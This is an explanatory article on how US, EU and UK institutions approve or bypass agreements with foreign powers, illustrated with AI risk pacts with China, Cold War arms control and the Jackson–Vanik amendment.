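# Democratic consent at home for AI risk agreements with authoritarian rivals

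## How democracies authorize agreements with foreign powers

An AI risk agreement is a promise between governments about how they will build, use or oversee artificial intelligence. Governments make such promises because each has something to fear from the other's systems, so a democracy may need them most with an authoritarian rival, a competing state whose rulers do not face free elections. For the United States, that rival is above all China. The agreement needs democratic consent, which is approval by the democracy's own institutions or public through a vote, a law, a review procedure or lasting support. The legal form the executive chooses largely determines how much consent is needed and from whom.

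Suppose the United States and China want to warn each other of serious AI accidents, so that if a software agent escapes from a test in one country and starts attacking computers in the other, nobody mistakes it for a deliberate attack. Or suppose they want to keep AI out of one dangerous use, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Xi Jinping needs no vote that he could lose. For much the same text, an American president may need the votes of 67 senators, a majority in each house of Congress, or no vote, depending on the form the agreement takes.

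### Four American routes

| Route | Who must approve | Who can end it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | In practice the president | Rare, and in long decline |
| Congressional–executive agreement | President and ordinary majorities in both houses, before or after the talks | President, unless the statute restricts this; Congress can also order it | Most binding agreements |
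| Sole executive agreement | President | President | Occasional |
| Political commitment (not binding) | President or an agency | President | Very common; no full count exists |

The US Constitution describes only one way for the federal government to make an agreement with a foreign power, the treaty. The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, the Senate votes on whether to consent, and the president then ratifies it. Consent requires two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 are there. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that the Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, which the president must accept in order to ratify.

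Congressional–executive agreements come in two kinds. Sometimes Congress votes on a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in the 1990s. Far more often, it passes a statute that lets the president make a general type of agreement in the future, and that vote counts as consent to whatever the president later signs under the statute. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, describe advance authorization as the primary form of executive agreement. They add that the statutes usually give little concrete guidance, so an agreement can bind the country before Congress or the public knows it exists. If a president based an AI agreement on a decades-old law about scientific cooperation, Congress would have approved the agreement only in the weak sense of having passed that law.

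A sole executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but it rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Most scholars think these powers are narrow and let the president recognize a foreign government or settle claims against one. Presidents have used them more broadly, as in the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Mulligan finds it unclear whether a court would give effect to such an agreement if Congress opposed it and the president's authority was doubtful.

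The remaining form of agreement is the political commitment, a promise that is not binding under international law. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that a breach has no legal consequences, so it creates no duty to make reparation and gives the other side no right to take countermeasures. Political commitments can still be important. One of them, the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, opened the way to normal relations between the United States and China. The line between political commitments and binding agreements is not very firm. An official of the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department's review of a draft may amount to an email asking for "intend to" in place of "shall". Governments can also disagree about whether an agreement they signed is binding. The United States regarded a 2019 migration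 agreement with Mexico as binding, but according to an American government lawyer, Mexico did not.

For decades, US presidents have been shifting from treaties to less formal agreements. Hathaway and colleagues count about 23 treaties a year that Bill Clinton sent to the Senate, about twelve a year under George W. Bush, about five a year under Barack Obama, and five in total during Donald Trump's first three and a half years. Executive agreements have made up well over 90 percent of binding agreements since the late 1930s, but their number is falling too. Clinton signed an average of 257 a year and Obama 148, and the State Department's series lists 62 for 2022. Nobody has a comparable series for political commitments, because no law required anyone to collect them until 2023. Bradley and colleagues assembled more than 3,000, partly through freedom-of-information requests to over twenty agencies.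 Because that is only a minimum, the growth in political commitments is harder to measure than the decline in treaties.

Political commitments appeal to presidents because they can cover practically any topic and need no vote. But the choice of form has some limits. Presidents have traditionally sent arms control agreements to the Senate, and a provision of the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or further legislation. That provision would probably cover a binding ban on a class of AI weapon, but it would not cover an accident hotline. Since it concerns obligations, a president could argue that it doesn't apply to a non-binding promise, even one about weapons.

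The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. The Constitution has no rule on how to end a treaty. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, Congress and the president shared the power through the nineteenth century, and presidents came to act alone in the twentieth. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that only the president can withdraw from treaties and that Congress cannot restrict this power. The Office's opinions bind the executive branch but not Congress or the courts.

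Congress has more control over withdrawal from agreements that rest on its own statutes. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization provides for a year's notice before withdrawal, and in 1986 Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto of a bill ordering the end of an air services agreement with South Africa. Where the statute sets no terms for withdrawal, the executive branch holds that the president may withdraw without Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel took that view of NAFTA in 2018, and no court ever ruled on it.

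### What Congress gets to see

Congress may still have a right to know about agreements it does not vote on. The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days after they entered into force. It did not cover political commitments. Congress rewrote the Act in 2022, and the new version took effect in September 2023.

The current text, the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires a report at least once a month to the party leaders of both houses and to the two committees on foreign affairs. The report must contain every international agreement, and every non-binding instrument of the kinds the Act covers, that the United States "signed, concluded, or otherwise finalized" in the previous month, and must describe the legal authority behind each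 one. Because the duty now begins at signature, Congress can see some binding agreements while there is still time to object. If a political commitment takes effect the day the leaders announce it, Congress receives the report after it is already in operation. The public waits longer, because the State Department must publish binding agreements within 120 days of their entry into force and covered non-binding ones at least every 120 days, with exceptions for classified texts and several other categories.

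A non-binding instrument comes under the Act if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either committee writes to the Secretary about it. The second route lets the minority party act alone. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that the ranking senator used it in April 2025 to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The next month's report included the diplomatic notes.

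The Act's reporting requirement has a large gap where AI agreements are likely to fall. It exempts any non-binding instrument that operates under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An accident-warning channel run by diplomats would probably be reportable, while the same channel between two military commands might not be. However, a military subject alone does not trigger the exemption. For example, the State Department has published the legal basis for a multilateral political understanding on responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

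Oral agreements are the other weak point. The Act requires that the substance of an oral international agreement "shall be reduced to writing", but it has no matching requirement for nonbinding oral promises. The Congressional Research Service thinks the definition could arguably cover them, but that a court might treat the omission as deliberate. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026, but no written statement released after the talks included it. Bradley and colleagues noted that the text of an earlier agreement between Obama and Xi, which both governments had announced, was still undisclosed as of 2023.

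Compliance with the Act has been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report on time and completely. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court let most of the case go ahead. The Congressional Research Service found that every statement published for a non-binding instrument through July 2026 relied on the same sentence about the president's authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs for its "detailed description" of legal authority. That sentence does not explain why any particular promise is within the president's power.

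### Brussels and London

The European Parliament can veto many of the European Union's agreements with foreign powers. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, concludes agreements for the Union. It must first obtain the Parliament's consent for several broad classes of agreement, including trade agreements, association agreements and agreements in fields where the Parliament is a full co-legislator. The Parliament can approve or reject an agreement but cannot amend it. Agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy do not need its consent, so a pact with Beijing on testing AI products for the European market would probably go to a vote, while a purely military one would not.

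The British Parliament can delay the ratification of a treaty. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that time, a minister may give reasons for going ahead, which starts a further 21 sitting days. The Commons can repeat this indefinitely and so, in theory, block the treaty, but it is not guaranteed a debate or a vote. The House of Lords can only force the government to explain itself. Neither the European nor the British procedure covers non-binding commitments, which American presidents favour, so leaders in Europe can also use them to avoid these procedures.

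### Bargaining with a legislature in the background

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, a 1988 article by the political scientist Robert Putnam, provides the standard model of how domestic approval affects international negotiations. In this model, each negotiator plays a two-level game, bargaining with other governments at one level and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs at the other. A negotiator's win-set is the range of possible agreements that would gain this approval at home. Two governments can reach a deal that holds only if their win-sets overlap.

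An invented case shows how this works. Three terms are on the table between Washington and Beijing:

- each side warns the other of serious AI accidents;
- each side admits the other's inspectors to its AI laboratories;
- the United States relaxes its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The president plans a congressional–executive agreement and will put the finished text to a vote, so the Senate and the House can each block it. The Senate will not allow chip sales without inspections, and the House will not accept Chinese inspectors in American laboratories on any terms.

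| Package | Senate | House | In the win-set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspections | yes | no | no |
| Chips | no | yes | no |
| Warnings and inspections | yes | no | no |
| Warnings and chips | no | yes | no |
| Inspections and chips | yes | no | no |
| All three | yes | no | no |

The Senate would pass five of the seven packages and the House three, but only one would pass both. Neither house is being especially unreasonable. Each would accept chip sales in some form, but their conditions are incompatible.

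Suppose Beijing wants both warnings and chips, but would accept warnings alone over no deal. The American negotiator can truthfully say that Congress will pass nothing else. Beijing signs, and the United States gets its warnings without giving up any chips, because its narrow win-set strengthened its bargaining position. This part of Putnam's argument goes back to Thomas Schelling, the economist of conflict, who saw that being unable to make concessions can be an advantage. Putnam also noticed that the envoys of an entrenched dictatorship are less able to use this advantage, because they have difficulty claiming credibly that domestic opinion rules out a concession.

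The same table produces the opposite result if Beijing will accept accident warnings only in return for chips. Nothing in the American win-set is then acceptable to it, and the talks fail, even if both leaders would privately have been happy with warnings and chips. The leaders might instead sign that package and watch the Senate vote it down. Putnam called this involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it could not deliver the votes. Beijing cannot see directly what Congress would accept, and it knows that every American negotiator has a reason to exaggerate how difficult Congress will be. If it mistakes a real limit for a bluff, it may hold out for terms that no one can give.

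The president could avoid both vetoes by making a political commitment, which could include any package the president can carry out under existing law. But after choosing a form that needs no vote, the president could hardly give Xi the excuse that Congress stands in the way of chip sales.

### Legality, legitimacy and durability

Arguments about such agreements often confuse legality, legitimacy and durability. An agreement is legal if the Constitution, a treaty or a statute allowed the executive to make that promise in that form. It is legitimate if the executive had the right to make it in the public's name, and a legal agreement may still lack legitimacy. For example, an agreement made under an old, vague statute can be legal even though no current member of Congress has voted on anything like it. The dispute over executive power begins with such cases. An agreement is durable if governments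 in fact still observe it after the leaders who made it have left or changed their minds.

Legislative approval and binding legal force may make an agreement more likely to last, but they don't guarantee it. Bradley and colleagues suggest that open debate and a vote in the legislature may tell a foreign partner more about the breadth and strength of American support than an official's word alone. They add that breaking a binding agreement may do more damage to a country's reputation. Both points are plausible, but there are exceptions. As Secretary of War under Theodore Roosevelt, William Howard Taft made an arrangement dividing authority over the cities at the two ends of the Panama Canal. He described it as temporary and revocable at will, but later administrations continued to observe it. The defence treaty with Taiwan had the consent of two thirds of the Senate, the strongest consent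 the American system can give. Carter ended it on his own authority as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, a step that a non-binding communiqué had helped prepare.

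## Arms control with the Soviet Union and Russia

The half-century of nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow is the closest precedent for limits on AI agreed with China. Most American senators expected the Soviet government to cheat, yet presidents got most of their agreements approved. The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

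| Agreement | Votes in Congress | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Senate 88–2 | George W. Bush withdrew, 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | House 330–7; Senate added a condition, 56–35; House accepted it, 308–4 | Ran out in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| SALT II (1979) | None | Largely observed until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Senate 93–5 | Trump withdrew, 2019 |
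| START II (1993) | Senate 87–4 | Never took effect |
| New START (2010) | Senate 71–26 | Expired, February 2026 |

### The clause that sends arms limits to Congress

A clause of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, requires a treaty or further legislation only for actions that would "obligate" the United States to limit its forces or arms "in a militarily significant manner". The 1961 version covered any obligation to limit arms. Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994, which gave presidents some room for minor limits.

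The statute does not define the phrase, and no court has settled what it means, but practice gives a rough idea. Presidents took binding ceilings on missiles and bombers to Congress. They did not take the hotline agreements or the 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents between warships at sea, because these regulated behaviour and did not limit the number of weapons.

The clause's use of "obligate" has mattered more. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from Europe and all of them from surface ships, and dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts. *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1997) points out that neither leader submitted these measures to a legislature. Few would dispute that dismantling 3,000 warheads was militarily significant, but the clause did not apply because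 Bush had not bound the United States to do it. A president could limit military AI in the same way, by announcing a restriction and inviting Beijing to match it.

The clause doesn't require a president who wants a binding limit to win two thirds of the Senate. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress can authorize an executive agreement that changes even an existing arms control treaty. Simple majorities in both houses would then be enough, although a filibuster can raise the number of votes needed in the Senate to 60.

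### SALT I and Jackson's condition

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the two senators who voted against it thought it immoral to give up a means of protecting the population. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Nixon sent it to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, which satisfied the clause.

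Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected to the missile numbers. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction, according to a history republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The administration replied that America's lead in multiple warheads, bombers and overseas bases made up the difference. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson answered, according to a news report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He expected the Soviet Union to catch up in quality and keep its advantage in quantity.

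Jackson first proposed a harsher text under which later Soviet conduct could end the agreement. After he dropped it, the administration came to support a milder condition. The Senate adopted this condition by 56 votes to 35, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

Jackson's condition was a nonbinding request that left the text Nixon had signed unchanged. But both governments could see from it what the next treaty would need in order to pass, and SALT II did set equal ceilings. The condition also answered a complaint from critics of SALT I by specifying what a better agreement would require. One critic told Congress in 1972, in testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), that supporters were defending a flawed agreement on the promise of better ones later.

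When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, SALT II was not ready. Jimmy Carter's administration said it would keep to the old limits as long as the Soviet Union did. It treated this commitment as a nonbinding statement of policy, which therefore did not need a new vote under the clause.

### SALT II, observed without a vote

Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. *SALT II*, a summary of the debate by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes a disagreement about the Soviet Union as much as about the treaty's text. Supporters thought that the two forces were essentially equal and that small differences between them did not matter. Opponents thought that Moscow was cooperating for its own purposes and that, with American forces falling behind, even small differences were dangerous.

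The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the SALT II treaty by only 9 votes to 6. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place. The invasion had nothing to do with missile ceilings, but it destroyed what trust there was, and the treaty needed that trust to win 67 votes.

Ronald Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, but as president he largely observed it on condition that the Soviet Union did too. In May 1986 he said that Moscow had broken its "political commitment" to the SALT agreements and that he would now plan American forces around the Soviet threat instead of the SALT limits, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. He still did not expect American forces to grow appreciably in number, according to the history republished by the Aerospace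 Corporation. The United States exceeded one of the limits that November.

SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 had it entered into force. The United States and the Soviet Union kept roughly to its limits beyond that date, even though the treaty was never ratified and the US president had campaigned against it. The most likely explanation is that the limits barely constrained the United States, which had no plans to build far beyond them, but put some restraint on Soviet production.

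### New START and the price of consent

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for on-site inspections. The Senate consented on 22 December 2010. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and got 71, including 13 from Republicans.

Obama made concessions to win Senate votes for New START. His administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear warheads, and he assured Senate leaders in writing that the treaty would not restrict his plans for missile defence. The Senate also required him to seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons within a year, but those talks produced no agreement. The spending was a more solid concession, and the rebuilding of the arsenal has continued since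 the treaty expired.

The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used it in 2021, and Biden needed no new Senate vote because the Senate had already approved the extension clause as part of the treaty. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though both governments said they still respected the numerical limits.

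New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that included China, which Beijing refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Trump called New START a "bad deal". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that extending it would not have helped the United States even if it had been legal, because a treaty with only one nuclear power was "inappropriate in 2026".

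No replacement has followed. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps toward limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it gave no timetable.

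### Why 91 percent support did not save the treaty

Four weeks before New START expired, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters about it for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which both favour arms control. NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91 percent wanted a new agreement with Russia, with 57 percent wanting to reduce both arsenals further and 34 percent wanting to keep the existing limits.

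The 91 percent figure is weak evidence of disagreement with Trump, because he also said he wanted a new agreement. A voter who agreed with him that New START was a bad deal and should be replaced by a better one could have answered yes. His policy did conflict with the wishes of the 87 percent, including 85 percent of his own voters, who wanted him to accept Putin's one-year offer.

Trump could disregard that majority with little political risk. Accepting the offer as a political commitment would have needed no vote in Congress, so no senator had to take a public position on it. Congress can reject an agreement, but it has no practical way to make a president conclude one. Public awareness of the expiry was also low, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledges in *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*, even after its own advertising campaign in Washington that January. Asked how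 a candidate's support for a deal with Russia would affect their vote, 54 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that candidate. Among Republicans, whose opinion mattered most to Trump, 41 percent said so and 53 percent said it would make no difference.

Russia's consent was also uncertain. When Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension would have to be formal. That is hard to reconcile with Putin's own offer. American public opinion could not have resolved this uncertainty.

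### Leaving without a vote

New START expired under its own terms, but presidents have also ended arms treaties that were still in force. The ABM Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, each let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. George W. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 because he wanted to build missile defences. Trump gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Neither president asked the Senate to approve the withdrawal, although 88 senators had voted for the ABM Treaty and 93 for the INF Treaty.

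Members of the House sued Bush, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2002 without deciding whether he had the power to withdraw. The court relied partly on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about the defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Supreme Court had dismissed without agreeing on a reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, which courts should leave to the elected branches. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because ending the treaty was part of recognizing the government in Beijing, a power that belongs to the president.

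None of this settles what happens if Congress forbids a withdrawal and the president withdraws anyway. The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, came close to testing this. A 2019 law required the executive to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department's 2020 opinion on treaty withdrawal defended that decision, but no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

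### Did the Senate's veto help?

On a favourable reading, the need for Senate consent led negotiators to reach better agreements with wider support. The best evidence is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests. The Senate approved it 98–0 in 1990, after the two governments had added stronger verification. Jackson's condition led to equal ceilings, and thirteen Republicans voted for New START, which gave both parties responsibility for it.

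But senators have not always insisted on verification. They approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia on strategic warheads with no votes against, although it contained no verification measures of its own. The president's party and reputation seem to have mattered at least as much as verification, and survey experiments on hawkish and dovish leaders are consistent with this.

The Senate rarely rejects arms control agreements outright. The Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (2015) counts about twenty agreements over sixty years that affected American weapons or military activities. The Senate voted down one and left three without a vote when it would probably have rejected them. Critics of the two-thirds rule say that it let a minority block useful limits, but the one treaty voted down, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, lost by 48 votes to 51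 in 1999 and would have failed under simple majority rule too.

START II supports the critics better. The treaty would have cut each side to at most 3,500 strategic warheads. In 1997 Washington and Moscow also agreed on which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed and which former Soviet republics it now bound. Senate Republicans, many of whom wanted to kill the ABM Treaty, made Bill Clinton promise to submit these side agreements to the Senate as one condition for acting on two unrelated treaties. Bunn and Rhinelander predicted that the ABM Treaty's opponents would block them. Russia's parliament, which could still defy its president in those years, approved START II in 2000 on condition that the Senate approve the side agreements. Clinton never sent them to the Senate, which was likely to reject them, and START II never took effect, even though 87 senators had voted for it.

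The veto therefore helped most when senators said early what the next agreement had to contain, as Jackson did, and left negotiators time to obtain it. The most harm came when opponents of one treaty could use the approval of another as leverage, and an AI agreement with China that depended on a separate deal over chips or Taiwan would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

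## The Jackson–Vanik amendment and trade tied to human rights

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other state's conduct on another. The best-known American case is the Jackson–Vanik amendment, section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974, which denied the Soviet Union ordinary tariffs and government-backed credit unless it let its citizens emigrate. It was named after Senator Henry Jackson, who had demanded equal missile ceilings, and Charles Vanik, a Democratic representative from Ohio. The amendment gave Congress a say in relations with Moscow, and later with Beijing, for decades. Whether it helped the people Jackson and Vanik wanted to help is still disputed.

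### How section 402 works

Under a 1951 law, the United States withdrew "most-favoured-nation" treatment from nearly all communist countries. Despite its name, this treatment is the ordinary tariff that a country charges most of its trading partners, and American law now calls it normal trade relations. Section 402 set the terms on which "nonmarket economy" countries that lacked ordinary tariffs on 3 January 1975 could regain them. The Act did not define "nonmarket economy", but according to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005), in practice it meant communist states other than Poland and Yugoslavia, which already had ordinary tariffs.

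The text in the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade* lists three practices that disqualify a country:

- denying its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate;
- charging more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents it requires;
- charging citizens more than a nominal sum because they want to leave.

A country that does any of these cannot receive ordinary tariffs, American government credits and guarantees, or a commercial agreement with the United States. The section opens by mentioning fundamental human rights, but its test covers only emigration, so a government that jailed its critics could still pass if it let people emigrate.

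The president can lift the bar by reporting to Congress, twice a year, that the country is in full compliance, or by issuing a waiver. To issue a waiver, the president must determine that it will "substantially promote" free emigration and must have received assurances about the country's future emigration practices. A waiver lasts a year. If the president recommends renewal by 3 June, it continues unless Congress overturns it by the end of August.

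At first, either house could end a waiver by voting against its renewal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overturn executive decisions this way, and in 1990 Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president can now keep a waiver with the support of just over a third of one house.

### How it passed, and why Moscow refused the terms

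In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their state education. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars, and it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States. Jackson and Vanik introduced their legislation in early October. About two weeks later, Richard Nixon's administration signed a trade agreement that promised ordinary tariffs on Soviet goods. Only Congress could authorize those tariffs, so Jackson could delay the agreement there.

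Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that ending the fee would satisfy Congress. By April 1973 Leonid Brezhnev was assuring visiting senators that he had suspended it. Jackson replied that the White House had "assumed that the tax is the only problem", according to *Jackson to Stand Firm on Amendment Despite Brezhnev*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. Seventy-six senators still supported him. The House adopted the emigration provision that December by 319 votes to 80.

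Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in August 1974, wanted the rest of the Trade Act because it would let him negotiate tariff cuts with other countries. His administration therefore accepted a compromise. On 18 October, Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters about how Moscow would treat people who applied to leave. Jackson accepted the presidential waiver and named 60,000 emigrants a year as a benchmark.

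Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had offered any assurances. Kissinger kept it private. On 3 December he told the Senate Finance Committee that no emigration figure could bind the Soviet government, as JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep JM-V Legislation Intact* reported. By his own later account, he also warned that Moscow would repudiate any claim of an agreement between governments. Some senators nonetheless believed the Soviets had accepted the compromise. The Senate adopted the amendment 88–0 on 13 December, and the Soviet news agency published Gromyko's letter five days later. Ford signed the Act on 3 January 1975, but in a White House statement (1975) he called some of its language "objectionable and discriminatory".

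In mid-January Kissinger announced that Moscow would not accept trade on these terms, and the 1972 agreement never took effect. The emigration test was only one reason. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975) reported that Congress had also limited new American government loans to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, when Moscow had hoped for some $8 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Kissinger about both measures on 18 December. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1974), he recorded that Kissinger seemed not to know about the loan limit and telephoned an aide to confirm it. Kissinger then told Ford that the administration had concentrated on Jackson's bill and neglected the one on credit.

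Dobrynin had an interest in showing Moscow that his protest had worked, but his account fits Kissinger's public statement a month later that the loan limit was "undoubtedly an important factor". Vanik denied that the emigration issue had caused the rejection, a convenient view for one of the amendment's sponsors. Kissinger had bargained with Jackson as if the senator could speak for all of Congress, while other legislators removed much of what Moscow wanted from the deal.

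### What the emigration figures show

The table adds up the figures for the destinations listed in Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The figures are rounded and include non-Jewish relatives.

| Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 1980 | 21,500 |
| 1971 | 13,050 | 1981 | 9,500 |
| 1972 | 31,650 | 1982 | 2,700 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 1983 | 1,300 |
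| 1974 | 20,600 | 1984 | 850 |
| 1975 | 13,200 | 1985 | 1,150 |
| 1976 | 14,300 | 1986 | 900 |
| 1977 | 16,800 | 1987 | 8,200 |
| 1978 | 28,900 | 1988 | 19,000 |
| 1979 | 51,400 | 1989 | about 70,000 |

The 1989 figure rests on a slightly different count, and a contemporary tally put it above 71,000.

Kissinger said the United States had pressed for emigration privately and "for a time, not ineffectively". Emigration rose thirtyfold between 1970 and 1972, and Jackson introduced his bill too late to have caused most of that increase. But the timing does not prove that private requests caused it. The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, dates Brezhnev's decision to relax the quotas to 1971, before his first summit with Nixon. Soviet Jews were also campaigning to leave, and Moscow may have wanted some of them gone.

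The amendment may not have caused the fall in emigration after 1973, which looks like better evidence against it. Ford cited the Soviet case when he said that well-meant restrictions "can have the opposite result". But emigration was already falling in 1974, before the amendment became law, and Kissinger told the senators that the reason was a matter for speculation. The war that broke out between Israel and its neighbours in October 1973 may have discouraged people from moving there. Departures for Israel halved in 1974, while the number of emigrants going elsewhere more than doubled. If Moscow had simply restricted emigration, both numbers should have fallen.

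Defenders of the amendment point to the later peaks in emigration. Natan Sharansky, who spent almost nine years in Soviet prisons and camps after campaigning for the right to emigrate, has long credited it with making it more damaging for the Soviet Union to keep people in. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry, similarly argues that emigration soared in 1978–79 and 1989–91 because Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from Washington.

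The events of 1979 count against this reading. The Soviet Union let out more than 51,000 people that year and got no waiver, while China received one in October. Moscow's first waiver came only in December 1990. Moscow also had other reasons to please Washington in 1979, above all the Senate's pending vote on SALT II. Many people blamed the later fall in emigration on the quarrel over Afghanistan, but researchers at the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, concluded from the monthly figures that Soviet leaders had decided on the cut in the summer of 1979, months before the invasion, according to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening controls on Soviet life in general, and the Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* attributed the 1987 rise in emigration to that policy.

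The emigration test did not change between 1975 and 1989, so it cannot alone explain why the number of people leaving each year ranged from 850 to about 70,000. Moscow seems to have let more people out when it wanted better relations with Washington. The amendment's standing offer may have become attractive at such times, or Soviet leaders may have acted because they knew that emigration pleased Americans, and would have done the same without a statute. Departure figures cannot separate these explanations. They are also an imperfect measure of Soviet policy because they do not show how many people wanted to leave.

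The education fee is stronger evidence that pressure worked. The Soviet leadership discussed Jewish emigration on 20 March 1973, when Jackson's amendment already had wide support in the Senate. Ten days later, Dobrynin sent Kissinger a message about emigration and the fee, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Moscow made this concession to prevent the amendment from becoming law, so the threat of the amendment may have achieved more than its passage.

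### The yearly vote on China

China kept its waiver every year from 1979 without much trouble until soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The House voted to end the waiver in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never did. In 1992 Congress passed two bills attaching further conditions to China's tariff status. George H. W. Bush vetoed both, and the Senate upheld his vetoes.

Few of these arguments were about emigration. Pregelj lists forced labour, religious freedom, the trade deficit, weapons proliferation and the exchange rate among the reasons members gave for ending the waiver. The statute's test was narrow, but the yearly deadline guaranteed a debate, and members used it to raise any complaint they had about China.

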